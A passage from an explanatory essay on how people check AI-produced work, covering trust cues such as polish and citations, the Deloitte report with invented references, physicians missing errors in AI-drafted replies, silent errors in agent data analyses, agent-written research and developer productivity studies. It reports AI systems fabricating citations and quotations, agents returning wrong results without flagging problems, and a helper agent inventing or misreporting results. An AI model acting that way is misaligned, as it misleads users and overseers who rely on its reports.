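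The calculation depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often polish appears in sound work than in faulty work. Multiplying the prior odds that a report is sound, here 7 to 3, by this ratio gives the new odds. For reports written by people, the ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds become 14 to 3, a probability of 82%. For AI reports, the ratio is 98/95, or about 1.03, so the odds barely change.

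A manager who keeps the old habit will be about 82% confident that a polished AI report is sound, when only 71% are. If the manager inspected only unpolished reports and always found the fault in a faulty one, they would inspect 320 of the human reports and catch 180 of the 300 faulty ones. With the AI reports, they would inspect only 29 and catch 15 faulty ones, missing the other 285.

Nobody has measured these percentages for agents, and the real figures will depend on the kind of work. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites studies in which language models improved grammar and fluency but could reduce depth or originality, a change that would weaken the cue. A process that looks reasonable can mislead people in much the same way, as it did some people who checked Magentic-UI's answers.

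### Longer explanations of the same answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a surface feature affects readers by varying the length of explanations while keeping the answers the same. In one experiment, 179 people each saw 40 answers to academic multiple-choice questions or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

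The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each answer had nine possible explanations, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest had about nine words and gave no reasons. Each participant saw only one version of an answer, and each version appeared about equally often for every question, so explanation length wasn't linked to answer quality.

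In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

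The longer explanations contained more reasons as well as more words, and a reader who knew the subject could have found a mistake in those reasons. These participants mostly lacked that knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions where they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Participants answering the trivia questions were also told not to look anything up. Someone who reads a long summary of their own project can compare it with what they know, so length might affect them less.

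Similarly, programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment on assertions were more confident with a poor explanation than with none. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people rated their trust in a code-review system in three conditions. They trusted it most with full explanations, which tied each justification to a specific change in the code. Such explanations could also make checking easier by showing readers where to look, but higher trust is not evidence that they checked.

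Participants were much less confident in an answer when its explanation included a statement that the AI was unsure. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than people did, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that expressed uncertainty when its internal probability was low, by keeping only the ratings where the explanation's wording matched that probability. In those ratings, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had read the models' ordinary explanations. Readers can therefore make good use of a statement of uncertainty if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong.

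### Citations that few people check

A citation is more useful than polish because the reader can open it. It can also work as decoration.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Some people saw an answer with references and others saw it without. References increased trust, with no detectable difference between valid references and broken or invented ones.

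Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw the plain version. They apparently looked at more but still didn't trust the bad references less. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask GPT-4 their own questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, and others got links chosen at random from those for other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones.

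Participants could see where a citation led only by hovering over its number, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). Random and relevant citations otherwise looked identical, so the lower trust in answers with random citations should have come from the few answers that people checked, or from chance differences between the groups. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55 for trust, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations.

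This suggests that a bad citation no longer raises readers' trust once they look at it. But the people who looked may have been suspicious already, and Ding and colleagues had few such cases. Both citation experiments measured trust, but neither tested whether people caught a planted error in the answer.

### Distrust of AI, and better work

Readers who know that AI produces polished text may already discount it. Li and Aral also showed people identical information labelled either as AI output or as ordinary search results. On average, people reported less trust in the AI version and were less willing to share it. The trust result is doubtful because it was the only one that lost statistical significance in a check that reshuffled which version each person had seen. People who used AI often were more trusting than those who didn't, and regular users of agents are probably more like the frequent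 users.

General distrust would also make the manager more cautious about every report but do little to identify the faulty ones. If the manager assumes that only half of AI reports are sound, they should still have almost exactly 50% confidence in a polished one. Distrust helps only if it leads to a check that would give different results for sound and faulty reports.

Checking less can also be sensible when the work is better. Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed about 95% of single coding requests. If the same share of the AI reports were sound, the manager would be right to be about 95% confident in a polished one. But that confidence would come from the system's record, and polish would add almost nothing to it.

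The Claude users may have reasoned this way, or their artifacts may have been simple. The Index doesn't record which artifacts were correct, so it can't show whether people skipped checks they needed. Anthropic finds the drop in checking noteworthy because Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, but doesn't show that the artifacts came from complex tasks.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same analysis, with the same planted error, either as plain chat text or as a formatted report. They would have to record what people checked outside the chat as well as in it. If people still checked the formatted report less, neither easier tasks nor better work could explain the difference.

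## Which errors experts catch in AI-written documents

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a 237-page report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had paid A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The report cited nonexistent research papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Fortune (2025) and other news outlets reported.

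Deloitte told the Department of Finance in a letter that, shortly before delivery, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool running on OpenAI's models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. An AI tool had also helped analyse the system's code, with the employment department's consent. This was AI-assisted writing, and nothing in the letter suggests that an agent carried out the review. But someone who gets back a completed list of citations, like an agent's user, has to check work they didn't do.

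### What the reviewers checked

Deloitte said in its letter that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Deloitte (2025) later apologized and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". So it isn't clear whether anyone who knew welfare law read the finished footnotes.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations looked at the footnotes too. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, according to e-mails the department released under freedom-of-information law. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had apparently been clicking on the links, but the references that later caused trouble had no links. They looked complete because they gave an author, a title, a publisher or journal, and page numbers.

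### How an outsider noticed

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government and alerted the media. The first he noticed was a reference to a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. The book's title suggested a subject outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press that he had never heard of the book and that it "sounded preposterous" (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Castanet).

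Someone who knew Crawford's work became suspicious of the book, but most readers would have had less reason to doubt it. Crawford is a real professor, the named publisher had published another of her books, and she had written blog posts with similar titles. Confirming the suspicion was easier because it only required asking Crawford, who replied that the book did not exist.

The report also gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited the article in support of a modular design for the welfare system. In an enquiry to the department, a journalist objected that the article argues against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic". A reader would need to know the article to judge who was right.

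After the journalist's enquiry, the department's staff checked the references one by one, which takes patience more than legal training. They couldn't find about a dozen of the works cited in the final report, although some of these may exist. One reference cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", but a checker found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes.

The staff made mistakes too. They marked another Carney article as accurate in two lists, although one list placed it in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. They probably found the article but didn't compare the other details. Finding a source also doesn't establish that it supports the sentence that cites it.

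### Corrections and a partial refund

On 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the department forwarded another enquiry, about a quotation from "Justice Davis" in a case called Amato. The judge's name is Davies, and the report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this more serious than the invented books because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was following the law.

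According to letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte told the department in September that the firm's chief risk officer had directed an independent review. Deloitte corrected the citations and the summary of the Amato case but kept its findings and recommendations. Rudge noticed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular source, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. Deloitte's first list of corrections gives some support to this view. Six footnotes had cited several different parts of the invented Crawford book, and Deloitte replaced the book in all six with the same book chapter.

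The department asked Deloitte to return its final payment of A$97,587, and Deloitte did. The Australian Greens complained in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) that this was only about 22% of the fee. The corrected report needed more corrections. Another version replaced it in February 2026, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

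### Twenty physicians and eighteen drafts

We can't tell from the Deloitte case how often experts catch errors, because nobody knows how many knowledgeable people read the report and noticed nothing. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often physicians catch them in a simulation with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

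Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

Only one physician corrected all four drafts. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors. Depending on the draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it without any edits, but at least 13 missed the error, so at least four edited each draft and still left the error in. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore include some that still contain the error.

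The physicians missed the four errors about equally often. Judging by the average, about 13 to 15 of the 20 missed the error in each draft, and 15 missed the sick child's condition. As practising physicians, most of them probably knew the signs of such an emergency but didn't use that knowledge while reviewing the draft.

But every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show that they would have done better writing their own replies. The summaries also don't report how often physicians "corrected" something that was already right. No real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the physicians less careful.

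### What each kind of knowledge reveals

A later Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia, contained errors that take almost no expertise to catch. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, relaying a Guardian story, describes one scenario in which the report listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave their total as $399 million instead of $659 million. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, so the faulty sums may not have come from AI. The report also repeatedly used a name that Curtin University dropped in 2010.

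| Error | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| Broken link | A click |
| Wrong total | Addition |
| Former name of a university | Local knowledge |
| Outdated vaccination advice | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| Book its supposed author never wrote | Familiarity with her work, or a search for the title |
| Invented quotation from a judge | The court's orders |
| Article that may not support the claim | Knowledge of the article's argument |
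| Child's emergency treated as a stomach bug | Knowledge of which symptoms need urgent care |

Experts are better at catching several of these errors, sometimes because they know the facts. A physician, for example, can see that vaccination advice is out of date. This knowledge helps only with facts the expert remembers, and hardly anyone remembers the paragraph numbers of a court order. Without the source, an expert can check such details little better than anyone else.

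Knowing what a document should contain helps experts catch omissions. A physician knows that a reply about a possible blood clot should tell the patient to get urgent care, so they can notice when a draft leaves that advice out, even if every sentence in it is true.

Experts can decide where to look for errors by noticing what seems implausible. Rudge didn't have to check every reference to become suspicious of one. But this doesn't help them catch plausible inventions. In the false quotation from the Amato case, the judge says that a decision-maker must have evidence that a debt is owed. A welfare lawyer might well expect a judge to say that, and so might be less inclined to look it up than someone with no expectation.

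### Why a ready draft can cancel the advantage

A physician who answers a message from scratch has to decide what is wrong with the child before writing anything, but one who is given a draft can start from its diagnosis. If the draft is about a stomach bug, it is natural to check whether the advice suits a stomach bug and is kind and clear. The draft may pass those checks even if the child has something else. Similarly, Biro and colleagues list "functional fixedness", a failure to see other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible, among the possible causes of missed errors.

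The paper also mentions automation complacency, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. In ordinary use, the share of sound drafts could be even higher. After the simulation, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Time pressure makes this worse because thorough checking can use up the time the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth researchers found that editing an AI-drafted reply can take physicians longer than writing one themselves, according to a C4TBH news item about a study presented in July 2026. When editing does take longer, a busy physician can save time with the draft only by checking it less thoroughly.

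Even careful people can check the wrong things when they follow a routine. The official who listed the broken links in Deloitte's report was thorough about formatting, and any other feedback was due by the end of the next day. Checking whether each cited book existed was a separate task, which the department did only after the journalist's enquiry.

Experts who have already formed their own opinion may be harder for an AI to mislead. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's judgments of teaching videos, including some judgments with planted errors, and could revise their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, and 17% of those revisions were reported as misdirected. If "misdirected" means that the revision moved towards the AI's error, that happened in only about 11 of 312 ratings. This may be because the experts had their own judgments to defend.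 However, they also revised only 17% of their ratings where the AI was right, so perhaps they just paid little attention to it.

### Experts and novices on the same text

The best way to test expertise would be to give experts and novices the same faulty documents. Several studies come close, but their participants judge who wrote a text rather than identify what is wrong with it.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes five experiments in which readers tried to tell 30 articles by people from 30 by AI, matched by title. Nonexperts did about as well as chance, while five experts were highly accurate. Their expertise came from often using ChatGPT for writing, so they knew the patterns of AI prose but not necessarily the subjects of the articles.

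Subject experts do much less well at telling AI text from human text. In one study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another in which healthcare professionals recognised 73% of messages written by GPT. They also mistook half of the doctors' messages for AI, so the 73% overstates how well they could tell the two apart.

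Recognising AI prose might make a reader more careful, but it doesn't show them which footnote is false. Rudge noticed a problem first, and suspected AI because a book seemed impossible. We can therefore learn little from the evidence on authorship about which errors experts and novices would find.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 Czech speakers and found that those who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Immediate feedback largely solved this problem, but experts who review AI drafts at work rarely get it.

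The nearest comparison comes from code, where more proficient programmers resolved more silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Experts may well have a similar advantage in catching document errors like the missed emergency. There is less reason to expect that advantage with broken links or wrong totals, which a patient novice could catch more often than a hurried specialist.

### Whether expert review is enough

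The best argument for relying on experts is that they can find errors nobody else would suspect and use AI drafts selectively. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots used few of the drafts they were offered and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them. So fewer faulty drafts may reach patients than the simulation suggests. Experts can also disagree with AI without rejecting everything. In *EduPanel*, they objected to 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct judgments.

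The physicians still missed more than half of the planted errors, and 19 of the 20 let at least one faulty draft through. Some edited the faulty drafts but left the errors in. The Deloitte report is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the firm admits that it didn't follow its own review process. It's harder to dismiss the fact that the report needed another correction after the independent review, though the department didn't specify in its notice what was wrong.

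Expert reviewers also miss errors in documents that people write. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 60 published papers in AI research, and human researchers confirmed 263 mistakes, more than four per paper. They considered 86 of these more substantive. The fair question is therefore whether AI drafts add more errors than reviewers can remove.

Given this evidence, having one expert read a finished draft is not a sufficient safeguard when a single missed error could do serious harm, though it may be good enough for low-stakes work.

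A second reviewer would help, though it's hard to say how much. If each physician independently catches a third of the errors, two would together catch about 56% and three about 70%. But they would all read the same plausible draft, so they might well miss the same errors.

AI reviewers also miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He did not measure false alarms, so an expert using these systems might also have to sort through many objections to correct text.

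## Hidden assumptions in data analyses and research done by agents

A reader who doubts a reference can look for the book, but can't check an agent's sales total that way. The agent calculated the number, and whether it is right depends on how each step treated the data.

### Four orders and five rows

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for total sales by warehouse. The shop has four orders of $100 each, so the total should be $400. The warehouses are listed in a separate shipments table, so the agent joins it to the orders table by matching order numbers. Order C was shipped in two parcels and has two rows in the shipments table.

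| Order | Amount | Parcel | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 1 | North |
| B | $100 | 2 | North |
| C | $100 | 3 | North |
| C | $100 | 4 | South |
| D | $100 | 5 | South |

The join copies the $100 for C onto both of C's rows. The agent adds up the column and reports $500. The code runs without an error, and the chart, with $300 for North and $200 for South, looks normal.

| Check | Result | Reveals the fault? |
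|---|---|---|
| Run the code again | $500 | No |
| Add up the five amounts by hand | $500 | No |
| Look for missing values | None | No |
| Look for identical rows | None, because the parcel numbers differ | No |
| Calculate the average sale | $100, as expected | No |
| Compare the total with the original orders | $500 against $400 | Yes |
| Count the rows before and after the join | 4, then 5 | Yes |
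| Look for repeated order numbers | C appears twice | Yes |

The first five checks use only the joined table, while the last three also use outside information, such as the original total or the knowledge that each order should count once.

Even these checks can fail. Suppose order D hasn't shipped yet. An inner join, a common type of join, drops any order that has no match in the other table, so D disappears while C still counts twice. The table then has four rows and a total of $400, which both look correct. Of the three checks, only the search for repeated order numbers still finds the fault.

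After the total is fixed, the owner still has to decide whether C's $100 belongs to North, belongs to South, or should be split equally between them, because no check can determine this.

Agents often produce wrong results that look normal, at least on test tasks. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), the agent DS-STAR gave a wrong answer without reporting a problem in 405 of 1,054 data-analysis tasks, and delivered nothing in only 84. In one case, an inner join ran successfully but lost a year of data. Another agent, with added checks on its operations and results, still gave wrong answers without reporting a problem in 289 tasks.

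### Warnings that users left alone

In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how people supervise an agent during this kind of work. Fifteen people from fields such as finance, botany and physics each had two 30-minute tasks. In one, they had to get the agent to build a model that predicts food delivery times, and in the other, a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for one task and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for the other, and participants didn't know which they had.

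Five people saw the agent's raw logs. Another five used a version of an existing tool, DiLLS, which summarised the agent's actions and showed warnings about suspicious steps. The last five used the researchers' own tool, MUSE, which summarised the stages of the analysis, showed the same kinds of warning, suggested repairs and offered to run checks.

| Tool | Successful tasks | Average confidence (out of 7) | Warnings fixed per person |
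|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logs | 5 of 10 | 4.20 | No warnings shown |
| DiLLS | 9 of 10 | 2.60 | 0.8 |
| MUSE | 9 of 10 | 5.80 | 2.8 |

People who succeeded more often were not always more confident. People with DiLLS succeeded as often as people with MUSE but were less than half as confident. They were also less confident than people with raw logs, who failed half of their tasks. Each group had five people, so differences in temperament could explain some of this. MUSE users said they trusted the results more, though they used its checking feature only five times in ten tasks.

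The success rates are weak evidence about undetected errors, because all seven failed tasks ran to the 30-minute limit. These participants probably ran out of time rather than accepted a faulty analysis.

The most common warning, at 56%, was for "unverified schema assumptions", which Chen and colleagues define as using a column without first checking that it exists. If there is no column called "price", the code will usually crash, and the user will find out. The warning doesn't cover misunderstandings of what the data means, such as assuming that "price" includes tax when it doesn't. That mistake would be worse, because the code would run anyway.

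Another 16% of warnings were for not looking for missing data, and 12% were for testing a model on only one split of the data. The researchers had configured the agent to use a single split, so the second group hardly counts as a mistake by the agent. A language model also produced the warnings by applying a list of rules, and many may have been harmless. People using DiLLS fixed only about four of their 39 warnings and still succeeded in nine of ten tasks.

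Participants requested seven revisions in response to warnings about method, such as the single split. Warnings about the subject matter or the structure of the data led to only two revisions and one question. Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on a warning when the fix is obvious and tend not to when it requires knowledge of the subject. That seems likely, since a botanist may not know how a telephone company records cancellations. But someone who can see that the code ran also has good reason to ignore a warning that a column might not exist.

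### Analysts and misread columns

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at misread data in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, a study from before agents were common. They asked 22 people with data analysis experience at a large software company to review analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which wrote and ran code for its users. Eight of the ten analyses contained an error. Participants had the original data, the intermediate tables, the code and a plain-English explanation.

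In one analysis, the AI assumed that a column named "2021" contained each hotel's ranking that year, but the column was a flag marking whether some condition applied. The AI stated this assumption in its explanation, and two analysts noticed the problem. Analysts often found errors faster when the AI had stated its assumptions, but Gu and colleagues did not deliberately vary whether assumptions were stated, so those errors may have been easier to find anyway.

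In another analysis, an AI made much the same mistake as the shop's agent. When asked how many flights arrived in a city, it counted rows of bookings, although one flight can have many bookings. An analyst with no experience of Python, the language of the code, became suspicious because "2800 flights felt like a lot" for one day. A software engineer with 15 years' experience compared the code and the explanation with the data and decided that the result "looked more or less correct". The engineer's mistake shows that someone can follow the code and still miss that it counts the wrong thing, though two people are too few to show that common sense beats programming skill.

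In 41 of 52 reviews, the analyst began by looking at what the AI had done rather than at whether the data made sense. Analysts noticed no issue in 18 reviews, but only 13 reviews were of a correct analysis. Analysts therefore missed a fault in at least five reviews, even though they had all just seen an AI error in a tutorial.

Participants in both studies worked with unfamiliar data. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026), by contrast, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. This kind of analysis first marks the boundary of each cell, then measures the cells and sorts them into types. If it draws one boundary around two cells, every later count will include the mistake.

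All ten biologists in Hugie and colleagues' study went back to the images to check the agent's work. The agent had made 75 visualisations across the sessions, but none were interactive, and four of the biologists opened the data in a separate image viewer. One of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight of the ten had difficulty following what the agent was doing. The study did not measure how many errors the biologists caught, but it shows that even experts can have to do a lot of work to display the right evidence.

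### Why misreadings are harder to catch

In an error of execution, the computer doesn't carry out the intended calculation, for example because the code crashes or has a misplaced minus sign. In an error of interpretation, the calculation runs as intended but doesn't answer the question. The double-counted order falls between the two, because the code ran as written but relied on the false assumption that each order has only one shipment.

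Errors of execution often leave a contradiction that people can find without knowing much about the subject, such as percentages that don't add up to 100. Errors of interpretation may leave no such contradiction. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a clinical analysis that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. The dates may all be accurate and the counts may all add up, so a reviewer has to know what the question was and what each date records to see the problem.

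Sometimes the data don't include a fact needed to interpret them. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes test scores whose scale and cut-off for "proficient" both changed in 2023. An agent that compares the years before and after will find a sudden shift and may attribute it to a policy introduced at the same time. Repeating the calculation won't reveal this mistake, because the arithmetic is correct.

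Reviewers may also share the agent's mistake. In an experiment described by Hugie and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when they matched the experts' own initial errors. Similarly, an owner who assumes each order has one shipment would see nothing wrong with the agent's join, which relies on the same assumption.

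Some questions of interpretation have several defensible answers. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing personas analysed the same four datasets and reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer found no major methodological errors in 137 of the 160 analyses. Three human reviewers checked a sample of 40, and in 31 of these at least two reviewers found no major errors.

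The paper concludes that sound methods can lead to opposite results. However, the human reviewers often disagreed (their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so most of them may have missed real errors in some analyses. Either way, someone who receives only one of these analyses can't tell from reading it that another reasonable one would have reversed the conclusion.

Misreadings are sometimes easier to catch than coding errors. Counting bookings as flights produced a suspiciously large number, but a join that loses a year of data may produce a plausible one.

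### Two research papers and their reviewers

Research involves even more interpretation, because the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

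One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate computing budget.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers were impressed by the literature reviews but rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

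In the second paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion would not follow even if every experiment had been carried out perfectly, because signals the agent didn't test might still help.

A careful general reader might have noticed that leap, and anyone could have noticed the dense writing. Readers would need to know the field better to see that much of the second paper repeated earlier work, or that the first used a possibly circular measure and had no good reason for its choice of personality traits. No general readers reviewed the papers, so this is a guess about what they would notice.

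The agents' own AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections, including that six failed statistics can't establish a general negative. But they listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Someone who delegated the research would have needed to know which caveats invalidated the conclusions. The agents handled factual errors better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results, and the main agent caught all five.

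*FIRE-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern when it asked agents to rediscover scientific findings. Most of the agents' errors came from planning the research or drawing conclusions, according to the language model that classified them.

The two case studies show that an agent can complete the engineering and still produce poor research, but not how often this happens. Both questions came from AI research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were also coauthors of the evaluation. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, and saw similar failures, so the failures are probably not due only to the first model or its software.

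The study is even less informative about what reviewers notice. Nobody gave the same papers to less specialised readers, so the study doesn't measure how much the authors' knowledge helped. Both papers were also clearly bad, and finding one false assumption in an otherwise good paper would be harder, even for the authors.

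## How fast people think they worked, and how fast they did

People can misjudge whether AI saved them time, as well as whether an agent's analysis is right. In an early 2025 study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

The tools in that trial are now well out of date, so the slowdown it found is a historical result. The programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is a separate finding, and better tools won't necessarily correct that misjudgment.

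### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks from their own work, such as bug reports and requested features, and completed 246 of them for $150 an hour. The tasks took two hours on average.

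Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on that task. The developers had described their tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end of the study, they estimated how much AI had changed their times. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

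| For a task of 100 minutes without AI | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured time runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the true slowdown may have been tiny. But even at 102 minutes, the developers would have been wrong to think AI had saved them a fifth of their time. So the evidence that they misjudged their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down substantially.

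The measured times are the developers' own reports of how long each task took, so the gap is between their records and their overall impression. They could also predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts correlated with the reported times at about 0.6. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so to judge AI's effect they had to imagine how long the task would have taken the other way. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours, and a 19% difference is hard to notice across such varied tasks without adding up the times.

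This explains why they could miss a slowdown, but not why they reported a speedup. They had forecast taking 24% less time and afterwards believed they had taken 20% less, so perhaps they mostly repeated what they had expected.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four of these were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable AI output (developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated), and over-optimism, which may lead people to use AI where it doesn't help. The researchers caution that people starting small projects or working in unfamiliar code might well be faster with AI. This fits Balepur and colleagues' experiment, where students who built a small game with an agent finished sooner.

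### Newer tools and missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimated in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced completion time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take the returning developers 82 minutes with it and the new ones 96. The intervals around these estimates run from 62 to 109 minutes and from 85 to 109, so both include no effect.

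These estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without it. Some declined to take part, and METR had made it easier to refuse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore lost the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. Another developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip required them to do without AI.

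Agents also made task time harder to define, because some developers did something unrelated while an agent worked and weren't sure how much time to report. If a developer spends five minutes giving instructions, works on another project for 20 minutes and then spends ten minutes reviewing the result, the task took either 15 or 35 minutes, depending on whether the 20 minutes count. Both answers are reasonable, but the choice may determine whether AI looks faster or slower than working by hand.

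Becker and colleagues think developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call their data very weak evidence of how much more. They plan to redesign the experiment and are considering shorter and better-paid trials, set tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The post doesn't report how fast developers believed they worked on average, so it doesn't show whether they had become better judges of their own speed.

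Estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, are another sign that the tools have changed. Epoch had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the work of 41 contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year before. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

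### Three times as fast, or twelve

People's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have grown much faster than the measured effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

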